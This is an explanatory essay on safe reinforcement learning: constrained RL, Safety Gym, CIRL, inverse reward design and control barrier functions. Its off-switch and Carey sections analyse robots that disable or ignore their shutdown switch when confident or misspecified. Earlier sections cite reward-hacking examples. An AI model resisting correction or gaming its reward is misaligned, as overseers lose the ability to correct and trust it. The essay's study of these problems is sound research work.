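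Some of Amodei and colleagues' suggestions came close to control theory. One was to let an agent explore freely only where the harm from its worst action is limited or reversible. They linked this to H-infinity control, a way of designing controllers that tolerate worst-case disturbances. They also described the separation as it stood in 2016. Researchers on cyber-physical systems, in which computers act on the physical world, had formally verified the US federal aircraft collision avoidance system, while "futurist" groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied very advanced AI. Both had done little with modern machine learning. Amodei and colleagues proposed a suite of toy environments with dangers that a careful agent could predict, covering "both physical and abstract catastrophes".

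OpenAI released a suite for the physical kind in November 2019 and announced it in *Safety Gym* (2019). Dario Amodei was an author of both papers. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei also proposed making constrained RL the standard way to state the safe exploration problem. OpenAI, which had alignment researchers on its staff, was thus recommending a method from safe RL.

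### The constrained problem

Constrained RL gives the system a cost as well as a reward. The cost is a second number that arrives after each step, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is a limit that a person chooses.

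OpenAI explained the appeal of constrained RL with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. In constrained RL, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues added that safety engineers already work this way, since they write requirements that keep a system away from hazards rather than trading hazards against performance in a single score.

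Suppose a serving robot can take two routes from the kitchen. The fast route cuts between the tables, earns a reward of 10 and has an expected cost of 0.3 collisions with chairs. The slow route follows the wall, earns 6 and has an expected cost of 0.05. The limit is 0.1 per trip. The fast route breaks the limit and the slow one leaves some of it unused, so the best policy picks between them at random. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, the limit requires

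$$0.3p + 0.05(1-p) \le 0.1$$

which gives $p \le 0.2$. With the fast route on 20 percent of trips, the robot earns $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 6 = 6.8$ on average.

The *Lagrangian method* finds such a policy by turning the limit into a price. It subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the amount of reward deducted for each unit of cost. After the deduction, the fast route is worth $10 - 0.3\lambda$ and the slow one $6 - 0.05\lambda$. The two are equal at $\lambda = 16$, where each is worth 5.2. The multiplier is also the rate at which reward increases as the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 would let the robot take the fast route on 24 percent of trips and earn 0.16 more reward, which is 16 times the change in the limit.

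A fixed penalty does not work the same way as a limit. With a penalty of 15 the robot always takes the fast route, and with a penalty of 17 it always takes the slow one. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found a similarly sharp change with a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty coefficient of 1 the robot incurred very high costs, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

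### Why the multiplier oscillates

Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so the algorithm searches for it during training. After each round, it measures the policy's cost and applies the rule

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + K\,(J_c - d)\bigr)$$

where $K$ sets the speed of adjustment. The price goes up while the robot exceeds the limit and down while it is below.

Suppose $K = 10$, the serving robot starts at $\lambda = 0$, and it switches at once to whichever route is worth more. On the fast route the robot is 0.2 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 2 per round. It takes eight rounds to reach 16, and in each of them the robot incurs three times the permitted cost. At 16 the routes are tied. If ties go to the fast route, the multiplier next rises to 18. The robot then changes to the slow route, where it is 0.05 under the limit, and the multiplier falls by 0.5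 per round. After four rounds it is back at 16 and the cycle repeats. The robot takes the fast route in one round out of five, so its long-run average cost equals the limit, but in every round its policy is either too risky or too cautious.

Neural networks usually change more gradually than this robot, and the delay can make the swings worse. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized the pattern from control theory. The rule above adds up past violations, which engineers call *integral* control. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and the high multiplier then pushes the cost well below it. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

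To remedy this, Stooke and colleagues used a PID controller, one of the most widely used devices in control engineering. It keeps the integral term and adds a *proportional* term, which responds to the current violation, and a *derivative* term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising. The derivative term lets the penalty increase before the cost reaches the limit. In their experiments, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and the derivative term removed overshoot. Using a much larger $K$ also stopped the oscillations, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robots received less reward.

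Control theory clearly helped safe RL here, and the change needed only a few extra lines of code. But the controller adjusts the training process rather than the robot, so it brings the average cost to the limit faster without preventing any particular collision.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues had already developed an algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), to try to avoid the violations during training. At each update, CPO searches only policies close to the current one and picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy qualifies, it takes a step that only reduces cost. It doesn't carry a multiplier from one round to the next.

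The method comes with a theorem. If the current policy is one that the network can represent and the update solves its problem exactly, the next policy's cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move in one update, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action with the new policy instead of the old one. The guarantee can be loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the second term is 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any possible total.

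In practice CPO did much better than that. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip, and to collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the cost near the limit, and almost exactly at it in the simpler tasks. A Lagrangian method with the same advantages overshot the limit. In one run it seemed to work until about iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

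### The benchmark and its results

Safety Gym was a harder test, with three simulated robots: a point that moves on a plane, a small car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The things to avoid are forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot can't memorize a path. The three robots, three tasks and three difficulty levels combine into 27 environments, 18 of which have constraints.

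An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode. They tested CPO and two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrangian penalty. The table gives each method's averages over the 18 environments as percentages of plain PPO's figures. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeded the limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost over all of training.

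| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost about two thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but removed only about 40 percent of the excess cost. This contradicted the 2017 result, and Joshua Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO, which mattered more in these harder environments. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 experiments used to tighten the constraint, and they ran each test only three times with hand-tuned settings. The table is therefore better evidence about these implementations than about the two ideas behind them.

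Doggo had the worst results. Without constraints, it learned to walk and scored well. With a Lagrangian penalty, it met or nearly met the limit, but its reward fell to 0 percent of plain PPO's when trained with PPO and about 5 percent when trained with TRPO.

OpenAI had described the aim as a car that learns to avoid accidents without having any, but the benchmark allowed many unsafe steps. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, and a run that met the limit on average throughout training could include 250,000 unsafe ones. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard methods that don't store past experience have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

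### Limits on average and limits on every run

In 1,000 trips, the best policy for the serving robot takes the fast route about 200 times and has about 60 collisions there. The other 800 trips add about 40. The average is 0.1 collisions per trip, exactly the limit, so the policy is "safe" by the definition of the problem even though one trip in five takes a route with three times that collision rate. If each route had to meet the limit separately, only the slow one would be allowed and the reward would drop from 6.8 to 6. If no trip could include a collision, neither route would be allowed. Control theorists impose this last requirement when they use a safe set.

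An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A policy that causes one disaster of cost 100 in 1,000 trips has the same expected cost as one that causes 100 small bumps of cost 1 in as many trips. In Safety Gym, a robot that takes no unsafe steps in half of its episodes and 50 in each of the others meets the limit of 25.

Ray and colleagues knew of stricter constraints than a limit on average cost, such as limits on the probability that the total cost passes some threshold, the average cost of the worst outcomes, or the expected cost in each state separately. Their environments output the costs and let users choose the constraint, but in their own experiments they limited the average.

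Researchers have since moved to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor that adds running tasks with speed limits and came with SafePO, a library of ready-made algorithms. The old methods are still the standard comparison. *CSPO* (2026) tests a new algorithm against PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and CPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and one of its aims is still to reduce oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also aims to reduce oscillation, using a more advanced controller that estimates disturbances and cancels them. It was tested only in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) gets a steadier multiplier by adding a stabilizing term to the objective.

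The bigger change is that more papers now evaluate the safety of individual runs. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to zero for all the standard algorithms and reports the probability that a run is safe. *SteinGate* (2026) reports the share of episodes that stay within the limit during the last fifth of training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single multiplier with a network that sets a separate multiplier for each state. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robots reach near-zero costs on the speed-limit tasks while a simulated adversary disturbs them. The comparison includes safety filters as well as Lagrangian methods.

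Safer methods still get less reward. *RECREG* (2026) compares four methods on the original navigation tasks. An unconstrained learner got the most reward but hardly reduced its violations. Two shielding methods, which override actions that look unsafe, had few violations but lower rewards. A Lagrangian method came between them on reward and struggled to reduce its violations.

### The dispute over relevance

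All of these methods need someone to define the cost. *CRAX* (2026), a faster benchmark, offers five kinds: touching a hazard, going too fast, rising too high, letting the wrong limb touch the ground and leaving a permitted area. Each is easy to measure in a simulator, but alignment researchers complain that the harms they worry about are often the ones nobody thought to measure. For example, the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task has one vase, and hitting it adds no cost. *Concrete Problems* used a broken vase as its standard example of a harm that the designer forgot to penalize.

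Ray and colleagues described this criticism as the view that constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", because a designer can get a cost wrong just as easily as a reward. They replied that a system could learn its costs from human feedback, just as it can learn its reward. They also conjectured that separating "do" from "don't" would make safety requirements easier to learn and to reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product is of little help with another, but the requirement "do not physically strike a human" applies to both.

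The second point is a real advantage, supported by the long-standing engineering practice of keeping safety requirements separate. But their experiments tested neither reply, since every cost was handwritten, and a cost learned from people can also be wrong. A few weeks later, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) started from the harder case, in which the agent does not know at first which states are unsafe and has to find out from human feedback. One of the paper's examples of an unsafe state is an embarrassing email to one's boss, which a collision sensor could not detect. Other researchers later trained language models with a learned cost and a Lagrangian multiplier.

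A second disagreement, on the forum LessWrong, was about whether safe exploration, as safe RL researchers use the term, is a safety problem for advanced AI. It took place under the post *Exploring safe exploration* by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had said that in machine learning the term means that an agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. Hubinger asked whose accident that would be. An engineer would call any unintended failure an accident, which covers most of AI safety. But if an accident is something the trained system itself did not intend, then avoiding accidents is a matter of competence, and more capable systems will do it better without any safety research.

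Hubinger preferred to define the field by distinguishing two kinds of exploration. Within an episode, a robot may look around because knowing the layout helps it reach the goal. Across episodes, the training algorithm makes it try things that may lower its reward now but produce useful data for later. On this definition, safe exploration research makes the second kind less harmful. Hubinger also regarded constraints as part of the objective, only written differently. Constrained RL, Safety Gym's main method, would then belong mostly to alignment, as a way to specify what people want, rather than to safety, where most people put it.

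Shah agreed that the usual definition doesn't suit powerful AI systems, because it takes the view of an engineer who stands outside the system. But it suits a company that wants to train a self-driving car without a single collision, and the engineer's knowledge can guide that training. Shah mainly asked alignment researchers not to give an established term a second meaning. When Shah asked for a case that would count under one definition but not the other, Hubinger offered none and answered that "accidental mistake" was too unclear a concept. Shah's argument was stronger, since a definition that is hard to apply to advanced AI can still be usable for cars.

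Safety Gym co-author Alex Ray, whose screen name is Aray, was not attached to any definition. Ray expected the boundary between episodes to disappear eventually, since people learn without one, and "accident" to become a matter of degree. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but engineers also want to avoid movements that slowly wear out its joints. Ray repeated a joke that, with current methods, a robot learns not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. Ray thought that, for now, anything that lets a system learn from fewer trials probably also makes exploration safer.

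Hubinger conceded to Ray that the post had probably distinguished too sharply between the two kinds of exploration, but still worried about systems that learn a goal of their own. Such a system will explore to pursue its goal better, but has no reason to look for evidence that the goal is wrong, so it can become steadily more competent at something nobody wanted. Safety Gym scores a robot on reward and on contact with listed hazards. A robot with the wrong goal could do well on both as long as that goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour in the test environments.

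## The off-switch game: safety as uncertainty about the objective

Safety Gym's robots take their reward and cost as given. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, started instead from the idea that a robot should be uncertain about its objective. If it could be wrong about what people want, it has a reason to watch them, ask them and let them switch it off. This idea grew out of research on robots that learn from people, which is also where reward learning fell in the citation clusters. Abbeel also worked on the constraint-based approach to safety, co-authoring Constrained Policy Optimization and the PID method for damping oscillations in competing algorithms.

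### Learning the objective from people

If a waiter always slows down when carrying full glasses, *inverse reinforcement learning* may infer a reward that penalises spilling. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the method needs a further rule for choosing among them.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning for alignment. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward rather than adopt it as its own. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were learning from it. A good teacher takes longer to make the coffee, because they also explain the steps and point out where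 the spare coffee is.

They therefore defined a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. The rules don't require the person to teach or the robot to learn, but both receive more reward if they do.

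In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two office items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49 and the robot initially treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects such expert behaviour would conclude from the two staples only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that $\theta$ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

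Computing the best pair of policies is difficult even in small games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) said that solving these games had remained intractable until then.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward rather than demonstrate a task, and a system can earn a high reward without doing what they wanted. Alignment researchers call this *specification gaming*, or reward hacking. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect more, and a boat in a racing game that circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Its main example is a related failure, in which the designer leaves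 something out. Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so the reward does not penalize lava, and the robot later drives into some.

*Inverse reward design* treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward $\tilde r$ if the resulting behaviour $\xi$ does well, in the training environment, by the true reward $r^*$:

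$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*(\xi)]\bigr)$$

The number $\beta$ represents how competent the designer is. There was no lava in training, so a reward that penalizes lava would have led to the same training behaviour as one that ignores it. The robot should therefore consider both equally plausible, whichever one Alice wrote. It then picks a path that does well under the worst of the plausible rewards, so it goes around the lava. This is similar to robust control, except that the worst case is taken over what the designer might have meant instead of over physical disturbances.

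Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps with 5 percent lava, after training on maps with none. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. With only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava indicator, it still did better than a robot that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and targets, since it could label lava as a target. The method has two limits that matter outside grid maps: a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses unexpected benefits, and the method can't be expected to work unless the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extended the idea to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments, and combined these rewards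 into one.

### The game

An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it has been switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks what would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

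- It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the switch. The result is worth $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means that it proposes the action and waits. The person then either allows it, for a value of $U$, or switches the robot off, for 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average. If the robot defers and the person always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the average is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. If the person errs one time in ten in either direction, deferring yields $0.6 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 4.6$. Deferring remains the best option until the person errs about 43 percent of the time.

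A more confident robot behaves differently:

| Probability of +10 | Act at once | Switch off | Defer, person never errs | Defer, person errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain about its objective gains nothing by deferring to a person who never errs, and loses by deferring to one who sometimes does. Even a less certain robot will bypass the switch if its confidence is high enough, above about 94.7 percent when the person errs one time in ten.

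Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good, and free information can't hurt a decision-maker. This result depends on the robot treating the button press as a judgment. If it regards the press as a random event, it never does better by deferring.

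For a fallible person and a normally distributed belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is how fast the person's probability of allowing an action rises with its value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer only to the extent that the person's choices track value. The paper's example of the opposite case is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

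In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible.

### Carey's objection

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deferred the question of what happens if the robot's model of the person's objective is wrong. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot can then lose its incentive to obey. Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported Carey's research.

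In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about the person's preferences, as the off-switch game requires. But it thinks the risky option is better in both cases, so nothing the person says can change its choice. The result is −50 in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than all the other games can add to it. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it.

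If engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the person can ask for the safe option and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. The average is then 0.9. But a robot that can avoid the situations in which the command works will do so if that increases its faulty reward. A large reward for shutting down makes healthy robots shut down too. Carey also tried giving the robot a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down. This worked when avoiding the switch carried a small penalty and failed when it carried a small benefit.

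Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed one answer, in which a robot obeys for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts the person's orders. If the model predicts them badly, the robot obeys from then on. Carey replied that a broken model can pass this test. Suppose the robot's software confuses a good action with a bad one and always performs the bad one. The robot will seem to have predicted every order for the good action correctly, and after the trial it will do the wrong thing indefinitely.

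In another reply, a commenter on the LessWrong post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* agreed that misspecification was a real problem but pointed out that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, so researchers had not given up on the framework. This is true, but Carey's argument was about how much has to be right. The off-switch theorem needs a correct prior and a correct reward model. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when most of the rest of the system is wrong. Safety engineers would recognize this design, which resembles the override that makes a learning helicopter climb when it gets too low. But Carey also required that the robot have no incentive to remove the module, which is the problem the off-switch game was designed to solve.

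The post itself questions three other assumptions: that the game happens once, that the person is rational and that asking for feedback carries no penalty. In the worked example, a robot that is 95 percent confident gains only 1 by deferring to a perfectly rational person, so it stops asking if the penalty for each question is greater than 1. Repetition matters because a robot that learns from each answer becomes less uncertain and so has less reason to defer. This may be fine if it has learned the person's preferences correctly, but if it has become certain of something false, the person's protests will not change what it does.

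### What a hard constraint buys

A designer can get a hard constraint wrong as easily as a reward, which is the same complaint made about costs in Safety Gym. If Alice had banned her robot from water and deep holes, it would still have driven into the lava. A sign error in a cost function would be as bad as the one in Carey's example.

But a hard constraint, unlike a reward, cannot be outweighed by any amount of reward. The robot that was 95 percent confident bypassed its switch for a gain of 0.05. Under a hard constraint against doing so, it would have waited at any level of confidence, but it would also have waited for the toddler. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the limit equals the lowest possible cost, usually zero. Safety Gym's limit of 25 was soft by this definition.

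An example from Liu and colleagues supports the Safety Gym team's conjecture that separate constraints are easier to reuse. The shortest path earns 10 but passes through a place that experts always avoid, and a path around it earns 9. One robot learns that the place is forbidden, and another learns a penalty of 1.5 for entering it. Both go around, since the short path is worth only 8.5 to the second robot. When the task changes so that the path around earns 8, the robot with the penalty takes the short path, while the robot with the constraint still goes around.

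Keeping the two specifications separate can also limit the harm from an error in the reward. If a correct collision constraint doesn't depend on the reward, a sign error in the reward can make the robot useless or perverse without making it hit anyone. This protection fails if both specifications come from the same faulty sensor or inaccurate model.

### Constraints learned from demonstrations

If constraints are hard to write, a robot can try to infer them too. Scobee and Sastry, also at Berkeley, argued in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a simple reward plus some hard constraints is often a shorter explanation of behaviour than a complicated reward. Their algorithm starts with a known reward and repeatedly adds whichever constraint makes the observed behaviour most probable. They tested it in simulation and on recordings of people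 walking around an obstacle.

On a grid, for example, the robot plans the shortest route to the goal and finds that the experts never take it. It infers that something on that route is forbidden, then plans again and repeats this until its route matches theirs. Several forbidden regions can usually explain the same detour, so a common rule is to choose the smallest set of constraints that accounts for it. But that set may leave out dangers that the experts had no reason to go near.

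Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the reward is known in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Drivers go to different places and have different styles, but they all keep their distance from other cars. The paper's method infers these shared limits from their trips and applies them to a new trip. The researchers also proved that inferring only a reward can be unsafe. For example, the best policy for the serving robot in the Safety Gym discussion took the fast route on 20 percent of trips. A reward can make that mix optimal only if both routes earn the same reward. Taking the fast route every time is then also optimal, even though it leads to three times the permitted collision rate.

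If two policies keep their average costs within the limits, so does any random mix of them. This safe RL method bases its guarantee on that fact and has the robot choose only among mixes of the demonstrators' policies. Lindner and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds and a driving simulation, where the learned constraints carried over to new tasks and inverse reinforcement learning often led to unsafe policies. The demonstrations must be safe but don't have to be optimal. The costs must also depend on features that the designer chose in advance, so, as in Alice's case, the guarantee doesn't cover a harm that none of those features captures.

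### Values in the objective, needs in the constraints

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac propose a way to combine the two ideas. They put a person's *values* in the objective, where the system can trade one against another, and treat the person's *needs* as hard constraints. Needs are the things whose violation would cause unacceptable and often irreparable damage. Alignment then depends on how well the system does on the objective, and the system must also be safe, which means meeting the person's needs at all times.

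For the robot arm that clears tables, not scalding the diner is plainly a need and keeping a half-finished glass of water is normally a value, but food is harder to classify. Most diners who dislike peanuts have a preference, but a diner with a severe allergy has a need, and the arm can't tell which by looking at the food. Bajcsy and Fisac anticipate this with four sources of needs. Designers can write down rules for everyone, a large model can supply common sense, a user can state a need directly, and the system can infer an unstated need from someone's behaviour. Only the first resembles the way a control engineer normally defines a failure set. The other three require the system to learn what people need, so defining the safety constraint becomes an alignment problem too.

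In their formalism, the true failure set contains every state that violates a critical need, but the system may not be able to observe it. For example, a chatbot may not detect that a remark has hurt someone. The guarantee therefore applies to an *inferred* failure set, the states in which the system infers that it *may* be in failure. This accounts for uncertainty about the objective in the constraint, much as inverse reward design does by planning for the worst plausible reward. It also has the same difficulty. The arm can't move if the set includes every remote possibility of failure. Limiting the set to likely harms requires someone to pick a threshold, which trades needs against usefulness after all. And if the system is confidently wrong about what counts as failure, as in Carey's example, the guarantee holds for the wrong set.

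Hard constraints also cannot rank the options when every option violates one of them. If the arm can avoid hitting one diner only by spilling hot soup on another, it needs an objective to compare the two harms. Bajcsy and Fisac also concede that learned systems will probably allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. The division therefore works best for needs that are few, widely shared and easy to detect, such as not being struck, and worst for psychological and social harm. Bajcsy and Fisac still propose a safety filter for dialogue based on the same definitions.

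Roboticists have also begun to use the vocabulary of alignment. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) put a stage called "safety value alignment" between safe exploration and collaboration with people. They ask, for example, whether an automated car should cut in line to reach its goal sooner. The paper is a research plan without experiments, but in it they observe that existing methods often neglect the possibility that people misstate the safety signals they give a robot. Safety Gym, with its handwritten costs, had left that problem aside.

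### Where the work and its authors went

Later theory mostly relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derived the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that it depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot and the person may each know only part of the state of the world. A robot with information that the person lacks may then resist shutdown even though both want the same outcome. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) presents a framework for several players that includes the original game as a special case.

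Some of the newest work no longer relies on uncertainty about preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority. They include deferring to people and keeping the off switch usable, and task reward comes last. No amount of task reward can outweigh the other objectives, so they work much like hard constraints, although the paper's subject is corrigibility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also doesn't require the system to infer what a person wants. It studies when to call on human oversight if people can check only some of the system's actions.

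Hadfield-Menell continued to work on alignment. In 2021, shortly before he joined MIT as an assistant professor, the podcast AXRP introduced the off-switch and CIRL papers as work on value alignment. Others in the same Berkeley circle brought the ideas into control theory. Jaime Fisac was the first author of *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), a CIRL paper written with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others. He had already published on reachability with the control theorists Claire Tomlin and Shankar Sastry. In 2020, Andrea Bajcsy wrote with Dragan and Tomlin about using robust control to predict human motion. Fisac and Bajcsy, who proposed separating values from needs, had learned both alignment and control theory from the same group of researchers.

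## A braking filter: how control theory guarantees collision avoidance

A hard constraint is useful only if the system can predict, before acting, which actions would lead to a violation. Control engineers can do this for many physical systems. *Human-AI Safety* introduces the problem with a self-driving car heading for a traffic jam. Accelerating doesn't cause an immediate collision, but the car may soon be unable to stop in time, however hard it brakes. If the obstacle is a wall instead of traffic, school physics is enough to work out what the car has to do.

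### The safe set and the barrier function

The car is 30 m from the wall and travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s every second (8 m/s²). The failure set contains every state in which the car touches the wall. The car is outside this set, but a car 1 m from the wall at the same speed is also outside it, even though it is certain to crash.

Full braking from 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds. The average speed in that time is 10 m/s, so the car covers 25 m. In general, the stopping distance is $v^2/(2a)$, where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the strongest braking. Subtracting it from the distance $d$ gives

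$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} = 30 - \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 5$$

so the car can still stop 5 m short of the wall. The safe set contains all states in which $h$ is zero or more. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe this construction in general terms. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, here full braking, and defines $h$ as the smallest margin that the system reaches while carrying it out.

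The next step is a rule for actions. Let $b$ be the braking that the car applies. The distance shrinks by $v$ metres per second, while the stopping distance shrinks by $vb/a$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{vb}{a}$$

Without braking, $h$ falls by 20 m every second. With full braking, it stays constant.

One possible rule is that $h$ must never fall. The formula then requires full braking at any distance, even a kilometre from the wall. Some older barrier methods had such a rule, and Ames and colleagues call it stronger than necessary. Another option is to apply the rule only when $h$ reaches zero, but then the car drives on at full speed until the last possible moment. A *control barrier function* allows something in between: $h$ may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it gets closer to zero. In the simplest version, it may fall no faster than $h$ itself, which here means by at most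 5 m per second:

$$-20 + \frac{20b}{8} \ge -5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b \ge 6$$

The car must therefore brake at 6 m/s² or more. If it follows the rule, $h$ is at least $5e^{-t}$ after $t$ seconds, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

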